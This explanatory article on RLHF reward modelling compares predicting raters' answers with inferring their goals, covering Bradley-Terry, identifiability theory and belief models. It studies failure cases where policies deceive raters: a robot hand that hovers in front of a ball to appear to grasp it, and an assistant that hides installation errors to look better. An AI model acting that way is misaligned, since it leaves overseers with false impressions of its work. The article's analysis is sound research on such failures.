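# Predicting raters' responses or inferring their goals in reward modelling

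## Two ways to read a rater's answer

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on judgements of its outputs made by raters, who may be paid annotators or ordinary users. Developers use it when they can recognise good behaviour but cannot write it down as a formula. Most people can tell whether a simulated robot has done a backflip or a chatbot has answered a question, but few could specify either in code. No rater could look at everything the system does during training, so developers train a second system, called a reward model, on a limited number of judgements to score any output. The first system then trains on these scores.

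A reward model learns only from a record of raters' answers, which a developer can read in two ways. The developer can aim only to predict what raters will say next time, or can treat each answer as evidence of what the rater wants, given by someone with limited information and time. The two readings should give similar scores when raters are careful and see everything, but the scores can differ greatly when raters make mistakes, when their preferences drift, or when the system being trained changes the raters.

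### How RLHF works

The design in general use follows one that Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, tried on Atari games and simulated robots. Three processes run side by side:

1. The policy, which is the system in training seen as a rule for choosing actions, acts in its environment. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts it to collect as much predicted reward as possible.
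2. Software picks pairs of clips from that behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and shows them to a rater. The rater picks the better clip, calls the two equal, or declines to compare them, in which case the pair drops out of the data.
3. A neural network, the reward model, learns to fit all the answers so far, and its new scores go back to the policy.

Contractors in those experiments typically took three to five seconds per answer. According to OpenAI's own account of the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated robot learned to backflip from about 900 comparisons. The comparisons took less than an hour of one person's time, while the policy went through about 70 hours of simulated experience.

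When the system is a chatbot, the rater compares two replies to a prompt. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also divide the method into collecting feedback, fitting a reward model and optimising the policy. In practice, developers repeat these steps.

### The Bradley-Terry model

A comparison yields very little, A or B, while the policy needs a number for each output. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a rule for paired comparisons that R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952. Each output has a score r, and the probability that a rater prefers output A to output B depends only on the difference between their scores:

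P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores mean a coin toss. A difference of 1 means a 73% preference for the higher-scoring output, and a difference of 2 means 88%. To find the scores, developers adjust the reward model until it minimises a loss, which for each comparison in the data is

loss = −log P(chosen output preferred to rejected output)

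The loss is small when the rater picked the output that the model scored higher, and it grows quickly when the model gave a high probability to the output the rater rejected.

| Score difference | Chance that the rater picks the higher-scoring output | Loss if the rater does | Loss if the rater picks the other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
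| 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 4.02 |

Suppose 100 raters see the same pair and 73 choose A. The total loss on that pair is smallest when the score difference is about 1, because the predicted probability then matches the observed share. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores with Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other.

Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the formula's predictions. The scores therefore have no natural zero. Differences between scores also add up, so if raters prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, the formula predicts that they will prefer A to C 88% of the time, whether or not they actually do.

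This is still the default in 2026. According to Lambert, the most common reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal representation of a prompt and reply into one score, and developers train it with the loss above. Other kinds estimate whether an answer is correct, or score each step of a chain of reasoning. Many developers also prompt an ordinary language model to act as judge, though Lambert finds that such judges tend to score lower than dedicated reward models on tests of reward modelling. Some newer designs drop the Bradley-Terry formula. *Robometer* (2026), a reward model for robots, takes two videos together and directly predicts which one better satisfies an instruction. It scored 0.655 on its developers' measure of how well a model ranks trajectories, compared with 0.325 for a Bradley-Terry variant. This design predicts preference labels better,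 but the result doesn't establish what those labels are evidence of.

### Response prediction and goal inference

A response-prediction model is a reward model built only to predict the rater's answer. Its developer treats the rater as a function from a pair of clips to a choice, and judges the model by how well it predicts the rater's choices on new pairs.

A goal-inference model uses the rater's choice as evidence of what the rater wants. To do this, it also needs a human model, an explicit assumption about how a person with a given goal arrives at an answer, including their mistakes and blind spots. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a goal given the answers is proportional to the probability that a person with that goal would give those answers, multiplied by the goal's prior probability.

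DeepMind and OpenAI described their joint 2017 work in terms of both prediction and inference. DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback* calls the network a "reward predictor", while OpenAI wrote of an algorithm that can "infer what humans want". Probably neither company meant its wording as a technical commitment.

OpenAI's post also contains the example that later writers often cite. A simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object, and raters judged it from video. The policy learned to place the hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it, and the raters approved.

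A response-prediction model correctly predicts here that raters will approve of clips in which the hand covers the ball, so the policy collects reward for appearing to grasp it. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe the goal-inference alternative, which is to work out what the rater believed had happened and treat the feedback as a judgement of that. If the rater believed the hand was holding the ball, the approval is evidence that the rater wants the hand to hold the ball. Reward should then go to actual grasping, not to hovering in front of the ball.

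This works only if the guess about the rater's belief is right. If the raters had seen through the illusion and approved of the hand for getting close, the same procedure would infer the wrong goal. Lang and Forré's basic theory assumes that everything about the feedback process is known except what the rater values. They acknowledge that nobody could specify a real person's beliefs so exactly, and they devote much of their paper to looking for a weaker requirement. The method also needs information that the raters lacked. A reward model with access only to the same video could not give different scores to a real grasp and a fake one that look identical on screen. In a simulation, this information is available because the computer has the positions of the hand and ball.

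OpenAI's developers addressed this by drawing thick white lines in the scene so that raters could judge depth. This remedy corrects the answers without changing how they are interpreted, so it needs no new model of the raters. It is hard to improve on where it is available, but someone must first notice that the raters are being fooled.

### One loss, two readings

It would be convenient if one could look at a training script and say which kind of reward model it produces. For the standard loss one cannot, and the reason is an assumption called Boltzmann rationality. It holds that people choose better options more often, with a probability that rises exponentially in an option's value:

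P(choice) is proportional to exp(β × value of the choice)

The parameter β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. At zero the choices are random, and as β grows they approach perfect consistency. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use this rule to interpret many kinds of human behaviour as evidence about a goal. For a comparison the only options are A and B, and the rule becomes

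P(A) = exp(β r(A)) / (exp(β r(A)) + exp(β r(B)))

With β set to 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. Minimising the Bradley-Terry loss therefore also means searching for the goal that best explains the answers, assuming that raters see each output accurately and make only random errors, which become rarer as the difference in value grows. Christiano and colleagues combine the two readings when they write that one can interpret the reward estimate as a "preference-predictor" by viewing it as "a latent factor explaining the human's judgments".

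The ordinary reward model is both a response-prediction model and a goal-inference model with the simplest possible human model. The distinction starts to matter once a developer changes the human model. Christiano and colleagues made a small change of this kind in 2017, when they assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, because people make errors at a constant rate even when one clip is far better than the other. Under that assumption, the predicted preference can never exceed 95%, and an 88% vote implies a score difference of about 2.5, compared with 2 under the plain formula. The policy therefore trains on different scores even though the raters' answers are the same.

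That adjustment would suit either camp, since it should also help to predict answers. Modelling what the rater could see is a bigger step. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), a paper on raters who observe only part of a system's behaviour, compares two reward models, both trained by logistic regression on the rater's choice probabilities for pairs of event sequences. One is trained as if the rater saw everything, as in classical RLHF, so it links each choice to what happened. The other is trained with a human model that includes the rater's partial view, so it links each choice to what the rater believed had happened.

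A response-prediction model uses the same score to predict the rater's answer and to train the policy. A goal-inference model uses an assumption about the rater to relate the predicted answer to the training score, so it can predict that a rater will approve of an output and still give that output a low score.

### Where the readings part

The two readings differ first on what counts as rater error. If the aim is to predict answers, only the unpredictable part of an answer is noise, and a good predictor learns the mistakes that raters make consistently. If the aim is to recover a goal, the human model has to account for those consistent mistakes, which Boltzmann rationality does not do. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) list framing effects, loss aversion and anchoring among the ways in which people systematically depart from the best choice.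 They also have reservations about adding the known biases to the human model, because the list might omit important ones.

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models one such error by setting the log-odds of a vote equal to a default tendency plus an attention factor multiplied by the real difference in value. If votes on a pair of outputs split 60–40, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a difference of about 0.4, which means the outputs are nearly equal in worth. In Xing's formula, with a default tendency of zero, a difference of 4 that raters hardly noticed, with an attention factor of 0.1, would produce the same split. Xing calls the first comparison hard because the values are close and the second hard because the difference is hidden, and warns that subtle misbehaviour by an AI system is of the hidden kind. The votes alone cannot distinguish the two cases, so a developer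 who wants to infer the raters' goal needs outside information, which a developer who wants only to predict votes does not need.

The two readings also give different scores to outputs that a rater would misjudge, though not every bad score comes from a rater's misjudgement. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) reproduces an experiment in which researchers froze a trained reward model and trained a new Atari-playing agent against it. The predicted reward rose while the game score fell sharply. The reward model had probably mispredicted raters' responses, since a rater who watched the new behaviour would presumably have marked it down, and new comparisons can correct that kind of error. In the robot hand example, new comparisons through the same camera would only confirm the error. A goal-inference model could avoid it, to the extent that its model of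 the rater is right about where raters go wrong.

A policy may also be able to change the rater. If training includes a person's later answers, a policy trained on predicted answers gets more reward by making that person easier to please. Inferring the rater's goal does not solve this by itself, because someone has to decide whether to use the goal the rater had before the change or the one they had after it. Leike and colleagues listed interference with users' feedback as a form of reward tampering, and left open whether tampering would be a problem in practice.

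### Inverse reinforcement learning and the 2018 objections

Goal inference is older than RLHF in its present form. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function that would explain a person's behaviour, usually from demonstrations. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem and gave algorithms for it in 2000. In Jeon and colleagues' framework, a demonstration is a choice from every path the person could have taken, so it can rule out more goals than a comparison between two paths. Their example is a robot that must cross a room with a rug in it. If a person prefers the path around the rug to the path over it, this shows that they want the robot to avoid the rug, but not where they want it to go, because both paths end at the same place. A demonstration of the path around the rug shows both, because many of the other paths the person could have chosen never reach the destination.

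The early argument for this approach was that people constantly reveal what they want, for example by pushing a robot aside or switching it off in a panic, and that a suitable human model lets us treat each act as evidence about one underlying goal. The human model must be chosen with care, however. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies people who are still finding out what is rewarding. It notes that Boltzmann rationality describes a failure to optimise, not learning, so it adds a separate assumption that the person's estimates converge on the truth.

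In a 2018 research agenda, Leike and colleagues proposed reward modelling as a way to build AI systems that act on their users' intentions. They assume that a model can learn those intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. For example, someone who cannot do a backflip can still recognise one. Leike and colleagues also raise two objections to inverse reinforcement learning.

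A person's behaviour does not uniquely determine their goal. For example, a reward function that gives zero to everything is consistent with anything a person does, because it makes every action equally good. Extra assumptions help, such as that the person is fully rational and that the system can choose which tasks to set. Leike and colleagues note that the problem is impossible to solve in its most general form.

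People also do not always act in ways that reveal their goals. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that a person pursues the reward directly, even when that is a poor way to communicate it. Telling a machine that you would like coffee at eight every morning is much easier than having it watch you make coffee at eight for several days.

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a variant that Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016, answers the coffee objection. It is a game in which the person knows the reward function, the machine does not, and both try to maximise it, so the person has a reason to teach the machine. Leike and colleagues reply that the result depends on the machine's starting assumptions about possible goals, and that nobody can prescribe how users should behave. They add that users are not fully aware of their own preferences. If they were, they could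 give the machine the reward function directly, and the game would be unnecessary.

The coffee objection has much less force against goal inference from ratings, because a rater who compares two outputs is deliberately telling the system something. The objection about identifiability still applies, as the 60–40 vote shows, and it applies to the agenda too. The agenda's stated target is the user's intentions rather than the user's answers, and it assumes that a model can learn those intentions from enough of the right data. Leike and colleagues wanted algorithms that would eventually adapt to the way people give feedback, but they recognized that such an algorithm would have to learn how to interpret feedback by using feedback it could not yet interpret. They suggested starting with well-established forms of feedback, such as comparisons and demonstrations, and building from there.

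## Theory: when goals can be recovered from ratings

Leike and colleagues illustrated the identifiability objection with a reward function that gives zero reward for everything, and a developer can rule out that function by hand. The problem is harder when raters make mistakes, because the developer must then learn both what they want and how they go wrong from the same answers. Theorists have found conditions under which this is possible, but each set includes an assumption about raters that the answers alone cannot confirm.

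### Any goal can fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, make the problem as easy as they can by assuming that a machine already knows what a person would do in every situation and how the world would respond. Watching the person would therefore teach it nothing more. It only has to split the person's behaviour into a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and what they call a planner, which turns a reward function into actions. The planner contains all of the person's reasoning, bias and ignorance. The pair explains the person's behaviour if applying the planner to the reward function produces exactly what the person does.

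Every reward function is part of some explanation, because one can always choose a planner that ignores the reward function and outputs the person's behaviour anyway. Armstrong and Mindermann pick out three explanations that work for anybody:

- The reward function pays 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, and the person always takes the action that pays most.
- The reward function pays −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, and the person always takes the action that pays least.
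- The reward function pays 0 for everything, and the person acts from fixed habit.

More generally, if a person's behaviour fits someone who pursues a reward R with certain biases, it also fits someone who pursues −R but acts as if pursuing R with those biases. Watching the person in more environments can resolve other kinds of ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning, but not this kind. Whatever policy the machine follows, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour would make its loss at least half the largest loss that any policy could suffer.

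The usual way to choose among competing explanations is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. If a planner and reward function explain the behaviour, running the planner on the reward function reproduces that behaviour. A few short instructions then turn the behaviour into any of the three odd explanations above, so none of them can be much more complex than the simplest explanation. Reversing a planner and its reward function also takes only a short instruction, so a sensible account of what someone wants and its exact opposite are about equally simple.

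The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which the sensible explanation is one character long. They also conjecture that a sensible explanation is more complicated than the odd ones, and support this by showing how much the sensible one must specify. For example, irrelevant numbers change how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, so the explanation must include the size of the bias in each case. People also disagree about which behaviour is irrational, and some change their minds when a researcher argues with them. If the conjecture were false, a sensible explanation would at best tie with the odd ones on simplicity, and it would still tie with its own reversal.

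Yet people judge each other's aims and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that these assumptions are not learned from observation. They call these normative assumptions, and hope that a machine given a few of them could learn the rest from data.

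The reversed explanation, in which raters vote against their own goals, is easy to dismiss for ratings. Only the product of β and the score matters in the Boltzmann formula, so a rater with β = −1 and scores of −r votes exactly like a rater with β = 1 and scores of r. Developers rule out the first case by assuming that β is positive, a normative assumption that nobody disputes. This ambiguity is more worrying when several explanations are plausible.

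### The longer answer

Suppose a rater compares many pairs of answers that are equally accurate, one long and one short, and picks the longer one 73% of the time. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the log-odds of that choice (the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities) are 1. If the rater has some real liking for length and some bias towards it, the votes fix only their sum:

value of length + bias towards length = 1

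| Explanation | Value of length | Bias | Predicted share for the longer answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The rater wants longer answers | 1 | 0 | 73% |
| The rater wants them a little and also mistakes length for effort | 0.4 | 0.6 | 73% |
| The rater dislikes length but mistakes it for thoroughness | −0.5 | 1.5 | 73% |

More votes of this kind would measure the 73% more precisely without saying anything about how to divide the 1.

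The division matters when length competes with something else. Suppose the developer knows from pairs of equal length that one factual error lowers an answer's value by 0.7. The rater now compares a long answer containing an error with a short answer that has none. If length is worth 1, the log-odds of choosing the long answer are 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, so the rater should choose it 57% of the time. If length is worth 0.4 and the rater has a bias of 0.6 toward long answers, the log-odds are 0.4 + 0.6 − 0.7, which is also 0.3. Both explanations predict the same choices, but in training the first scores the long answer 0.3 above the short one and the second scores it 0.3 below. Only a policy trained on the first scores will learn to pad its answers even when this introduces errors.

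A developer can separate the two explanations by adding information or assumptions. One way is to ask raters again with more time and a visible word count. If the share choosing the longer answer falls to 60%, or log-odds of 0.4, the developer might conclude that length is really worth 0.4. This assumes that the slower judgment reflects what the rater wants and the quicker one contains the mistake. Another way is to assume that value grows in proportion to the extra length while the bias stays the same for any noticeable difference. If 100 extra words give log-odds of 1 and 200 give 1.4, then 100 words are worth 0.4 and the bias is 0.6. These estimates will be wrong if the bias actually varies with length.

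### Unlimited data does not supply the error model

Paul Christiano, the lead author of the 2017 Atari experiments, had made a similar argument in 2015. What he called the easy goal inference problem is to find any reasonable approximation to what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a complete lookup table of what that person would do after any sequence of observations. He thought that even this problem was wide open.

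Christiano argued that a perfectly accurate model of a person reproduces the person's mistakes too. To do better than the person, a system needs an error model, which specifies the parts of the behaviour to drop. Developers can't choose an error model by accuracy, their usual standard for judging models, because any number of error models reproduce the behaviour equally well. Christiano also doubted that there is a principled answer to what the human brain is optimising, other than reproductive success, which is not the answer anyone wants. He thought that simple error models were good enough for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company.

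In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues model a person as a planner who looks ahead a limited way, acts, and then plans again. This assumption lets their system infer a goal even from actions that fail to reach it, which fits with Christiano's view of narrow domains.

One part of Christiano's argument is weaker for ratings. People can judge a backflip that they couldn't do, so a perfect predictor of ratings is limited by the rater's judgement rather than the rater's skill. The error model is still needed where that judgement is wrong.

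A plausible but wrong assumption can also lead to wrong inferences, as Steinhardt and Evans show with cases from inverse reinforcement learning. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a system that assumes people know everything relevant would infer that the person wanted a walk and not a drink. In another case, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious paper, and a system infers from her behaviour how much she cares about it. If the system assumes that she is rational apart from random noise, then after she has put the paper off for six days it is very confident that she doesn't care. When she finishes on the last day, it attributes the whole sequence to noise and returns to roughly its starting estimate. A system that allows that Alice may overweight the present never becomes confident that she doesn't care.

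A model can make these mistakes and still predict well. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a person who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A system that infers that the person enjoys boredom predicts 99% of their actions correctly, and one that infers the goal could score lower because of small errors elsewhere. Similarly, suppose only one comparison in a hundred contains a confident answer that raters can see is wrong. A reward model that gives confident answers higher scores could predict the other 99 votes, and a developer comparing models by accuracy might see a difference of only one percentage point.

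Steinhardt and Evans think it is reasonable to expect a system with the right goal to also predict finer details better, such as how the person goes about the boring task, but they don't think this is reliable. They point out that language models that ignored grammatical structure had predicted text better than models built around it. They suggest identifying the few predictions that depend most on the goal and concentrating on getting those right.

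### How accurate the human model has to be

Skalse and Abate (2024) write in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that the most common models of human behaviour in this field assume that people are optimal, Boltzmann-rational, or follow a related rule for noisy choices in sequence. The true relationship between people's preferences and their behaviour is much more complex, so it matters how much a somewhat wrong model of people distorts the inferred goals.

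Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, study a system that infers reward parameters from a person's actions. It assumes a human model and chooses the parameters under which that model makes the observed actions most likely. They measure error in the human model by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows as they differ, and error in the reward by the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters.

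Their first theorem applies to any task with a continuous range of actions, any set of observed actions and any assumed human model. It shows that a person can differ from the model by an arbitrarily small amount and still cause the squared error of the inference to exceed half of its largest possible value. In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a hidden parameter decides whether low or high numbers are more rewarding. The person behaves exactly as the model predicts unless the parameter is almost 0, in which case they overvalue a tiny interval around one particular number by a factor of a billion. If that number is 1 and the person chooses it, the system infers a parameter near 1 when the true value is near 0. The interval can be so narrow that the person and the model hardly differ.

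Hong and colleagues call this construction adversarial, because the bias sits exactly on the actions that the system happened to observe. They then prove a more encouraging result under two assumptions:

- Exactly one set of reward parameters best explains the data under the true human model.
- The true and assumed human models are both strongly log-concave in the reward parameters. This means that if you plot the logarithm of any action's probability against the parameters, the curve bends downwards everywhere, by at least some fixed amount c.

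Under these assumptions,

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence between true and assumed behaviour

where the average is over the situations that the person encounters, and the comparison uses the true reward. The bound is linear in the squared error, so a human model with a quarter of the divergence halves the guaranteed error in the parameters themselves.

A person can act sensibly and still violate the log-concavity assumption, although it sounds mild. Intuitively, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more valuable should never make them switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues give a simple counterexample on a three-by-three grid, where going up is the best move when the parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6.

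In the length example, the error can stay within the theorem's bound and still be large enough to make the padded, inaccurate answer score higher than the correct one. Suppose length is really worth 0.4 and the rater has a bias of 0.6, but the developer's model of the rater includes no bias. With the true value of 0.4, the developer's model predicts that 60% of votes go to the longer answer, while the rater gives it 73%. The KL divergence between these is about 0.038. The developer infers a value of 1, so the squared error is 0.6² = 0.36. If the value of length must lie between 0 and 1, then c is about 0.14 and the bound is about 0.55, which is above the squared error.

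It also measures the human model's error at the true reward, which nobody knows. The developer can test the model only on votes, which the model with no bias and a value of 1 predicts exactly, at 73%. Under Hong and colleagues' assumptions, a better human model does lead to a better reward, but a developer may be unable to tell from votes that the human model has improved. As they acknowledge, their uniqueness assumption also sets aside the more familiar problem that several reward functions can explain the same behaviour even when the human model is known.

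The guarantee can be very loose for particular biases. If people misjudge how likely their actions are to have a given effect, the bound on the KL divergence is the size of the misjudgement multiplied by a factor that depends on the task. In Hong and colleagues' grid worlds (five actions, rewards up to 4 and a discount factor of 0.98), that factor is 100,000. The errors in their simulations, and in a test with data from ten people playing a lunar landing game, were much smaller than the bound allows.

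The results above concern demonstrations. For ratings, if the score is a weighted sum of features, the logarithm of the Bradley-Terry probability is concave in the weights. But a single comparison gives no information about features that have the same value in both outputs, so strong log-concavity can hold only on average over a sufficiently varied set of comparisons. Strong log-concavity is not guaranteed when the score comes from a large neural network.

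### Raters who see only part of what happened

The goal can be recovered from ratings in one idealised case, where raters see everything a policy does and choose between whole sequences of events by the Boltzmann rule with some positive β. The logistic formula can then be inverted to get the difference between two sequences' total rewards from the exact probability of choosing one over the other. These differences determine the total reward of every sequence up to a constant and, if β is unknown, a scale. Neither the constant nor the scale affects which policy is best.

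*When Your AIs Deceive You* examines what happens when raters see only part of what happened. This is common. For example, a chatbot's users rate its answers without seeing the web pages it has read. In the paper's model, the rater assigns a probability to each full sequence of events that could have produced what they saw, then makes a Boltzmann-rational choice based on the expected total reward. If the developer applies ordinary RLHF to these choices, it learns to score each sequence by how good it looks to the rater, so the policy with the highest score is the one that looks best.

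The paper's example is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. When no message appears, the user can't tell whether the assistant left the computer alone or botched the installation and hid the error. Put some illustrative numbers on it. A successful installation, which the user can see, is worth 1. Leaving the computer alone is worth 0, and a botched installation is worth −1. The user who sees no message thinks there is a 90% chance that the assistant did nothing, so silence looks like −0.1. If an attempt succeeds 40% of the time, the options compare as follows:

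| Policy | How good it looks on average | True average value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leave the computer alone | −0.1 | 0 |
| Try, and show any error | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Try, and hide any error | 0.34 | −0.2 |

Leaving the computer alone is best for the user, and ordinary RLHF would teach the assistant to try and hide its errors.

The paper proves that, if the same events always look the same to the rater, a policy that looks best to the rater but isn't must show at least one of two failures when compared with the truly best policy. In deceptive inflation, it leads the rater to overestimate its performance by more than the best policy would, for example by hiding errors. In overjustification, it gives up some real performance to make a good impression. After a successful installation, for example, an assistant might clutter its output with long logs to convince the user that it worked.

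These results assume that raters don't know which policy they are judging. If raters knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly about it, they would discount a clean log from an assistant that hides errors, and appearance would match reality on average. The paper describes this as unrealistic and Boltzmann rationality as an optimistic assumption, since real raters probably do worse. It also cites experiments in which language models learned to mislead evaluators who had limited time or information.

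A developer who knows what raters believe can correct for those beliefs. The paper shows that the raters' choices then determine the total reward of every sequence, up to a constant and a remaining set of possibilities called the ambiguity. The ambiguity disappears in some settings, but in others it is large enough that a policy that fits all the feedback could still be arbitrarily bad.

### From beliefs about events to beliefs about features

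No real rater assigns probabilities to whole sequences of events, and no developer could write them down. Lang and Forré replace these sequences with features, which are properties that matter to the rater, such as whether a piece of code is simple or contains a vulnerability. Their theory has five parts:

1. There is a list of features that the rater cares about.
2. An ontology gives the strength of each feature in each thing that could actually happen.
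3. The rater attaches a reward to each feature. The true value of an event is the sum, over all features, of strength × reward.
4. A feature belief gives the strength of each feature that the rater thinks is present after seeing an observation.
5. The rater's feedback is the sum, over all features, of believed strength × reward.

Lang and Forré assume for simplicity that raters can state this last number directly, instead of only comparing pairs. A belief model consists of the features, the ontology, the feature beliefs and any prior restriction on the rewards. Given this model, the developer looks for feature rewards that reproduce all the feedback and uses them to calculate the value of what actually happened.

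Different sets of feature rewards may produce the same feedback. This happens exactly when the difference between them contributes nothing to the feedback on any observation. The ambiguity consists of all the changes that such differences could make to the value of real events. Lang and Forré call the belief model complete if there are no such changes. This holds whenever the true features of every possible event can be written as a weighted combination of the features that raters believed they saw. Raters may be wrong about individual observations, as long as their beliefs as a whole are varied enough.

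### The robot hand

The robot hand from OpenAI's 2017 post is a small enough example to calculate in full. It has two features, "the hand grasps the ball" and "the hand is merely in front of the ball". The rater values grasping at 1 and being in front at 0, but the developer doesn't know these values, which we can call g and x. There are two videos, and the rater believes both show a grasp.

| Video | What happened (grasp, in front) | What the rater believes | Feedback | True value in terms of g and x |
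| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hand grasps the ball | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | g |
| Hand is in front of the ball | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 | x |

A response-prediction model learns that both videos get a rating of 1 and rewards the policy equally for both. A goal-inference model with the correct belief model gets the same equation from each video, g × 1 + x × 0 = 1, because the rater's belief is the same in both cases. So g = 1, and x can take any value.

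The inference correctly attributes the approval to grasping, but there is no evidence about whether hovering in front of the ball is worth anything. If x, the reward for hovering, were 5, all the feedback would be the same, yet the policy should always hover. As long as no video makes the rater believe that the hand is merely in front of the ball, the reward for being there stays undetermined.

The developer could give any reward that the feedback doesn't constrain a default value, such as zero. Here that gives the right answer only because hovering really is worth 0. In Lang and Forré's example about code, the evaluator never notices a security vulnerability. The feedback is then consistent with a reward for vulnerabilities, and a default of zero would treat them as harmless.

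A better remedy is to add a third video, filmed from the side, in which the rater can see that the hand isn't touching the ball. The rater now believes (0, 1) and gives feedback of 0, so x = 0. The belief model is complete, and the misjudged video no longer does any harm. In the code example, one sample in which the evaluator spots a vulnerability has the same effect.

A little doubt on the rater's part would also be enough in principle. Suppose the rater thinks the second video has a 0.9 probability of showing a grasp and a 0.1 probability of showing a hand in front. The feedback is 0.9, and with g = 1 the equation 0.9g + 0.1x = 0.9 gives x = 0. But x has a weight of only 0.1, so any error in the feedback is multiplied by ten. If the rater says 0.95 instead of 0.9, the developer gets x = 0.5.

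An error in the belief model has a similar effect. Suppose the rater is certain of a grasp and gives feedback of 1, but the developer assumes the 0.9 and 0.1 split. The equation becomes 0.9 + 0.1x = 1, so x = 1. By assuming slightly too much doubt, the developer rewards hovering as much as grasping, just as a response-prediction model does. If the feedback is also 0.05 too high, x = 1.5 and hovering gets a higher reward than grasping. This is worse than the response-prediction model, which would have scored hovering at 1.05.

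### Belief models that cover the true one

Lang and Forré show that a developer can use a belief model that covers the rater's instead of the rater's exact model. Model A covers model B if, for every set of feature rewards in B, some set in A gives the same values to real events and the same feedback on observations. The developer's model must be flexible enough to imitate the rater's features, but it doesn't need to contain them. If it covers the rater's model and is also complete, the developer recovers the correct values.

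These two requirements conflict, because a more flexible model is more likely to cover the true one but is at least as ambiguous. Lang and Forré illustrate this with a hand that can press a button on a two-by-two grid, where a rater watching from below can't tell the upper row from the lower. The rater doesn't care how the scene is rotated or mirrored. The developer uses a model with a separate reward for pressing in every position, and adds the condition that rotated and mirrored positions must have equal rewards. This model covers the rater's and leaves no ambiguity. Without the condition, it still covers the rater's model but isn't complete. The feedback would then be consistent with a reward of 1 for pressing beside the button in one position and −1 in its mirror image, because the rater can't tell the two apart and the rewards cancel out. The condition that removes the ambiguity is a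 prior assumption about what raters care about.

Lang and Forré also propose a way to build a covering model from foundation models, which are large neural networks trained on broad data:

1. Feed a record of what actually happened into a capable network, and treat its internal activations as the features.
2. Feed what the rater saw into a version of the network that understands it as the rater would, and treat those activations as the believed features.
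3. Fit one weight per activation so that the weighted sum of the believed features matches the rater's feedback.
4. Apply the same weights to the activations from step 1 to score what actually happened.

This requires a linear translation from the network's activations to the rater's own features that also translates the beliefs correctly. The theory only needs this translation to exist, so nobody has to find it. Lang and Forré take some encouragement from sparse autoencoders, which translate a network's activations linearly into concepts that people recognise.

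They call the second step the most speculative. They suggest prompting the network to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version of it that might share the rater's blind spots. It isn't clear that either would work, because a network can imitate a person's answers in its output while its activations still contain what the person doesn't know. The proposal also requires that raters at least sometimes notice each bad feature that can occur, which is the side-view condition from the robot hand example. The guarantee is weaker if raters compare pairs instead of giving numerical ratings, and the theory has no approximate version for a model that nearly covers the true one. The robot hand calculation suggests that a nearly correct model could still go badly wrong.

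### Whether response prediction avoids the problem

Response prediction avoids nearly all of these problems when the aim is only to predict votes. It doesn't have to divide the preference for longer answers into value and bias, and it needs no list of features or theory of belief. A developer can also test it on votes not used in training, but no comparable test exists for the part of a human model that separates what raters want from their mistakes.

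But RLHF also trains the policy on those predictions, treating them as the value of the output. This amounts to setting the bias to 0 and the value to 1 in the length example, and setting x to 1 in the robot hand example. Response prediction thus implicitly selects one of the explanations that fit the votes. It is essentially the first of Armstrong and Mindermann's three explanations, in which whatever the person picks is good and the person always picks the best.

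Treating raters' answers as the truth may still be reasonable. It does little harm if raters judge most outputs correctly, and a belief model with a small mistake can do worse, as in the hovering hand example. Goal inference does better when raters can't see everything. A few side-view videos then let the developer interpret thousands of ordinary ones, as long as the reward model has a record of what really happened.

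Goal inference can also show where evidence is missing. In the robot hand example, the developer can see from the unknown x which video to collect next. A response-prediction model would have been trained on many consistent votes for the hovering hand, and the developer could not tell from its predictions that the question was still open.

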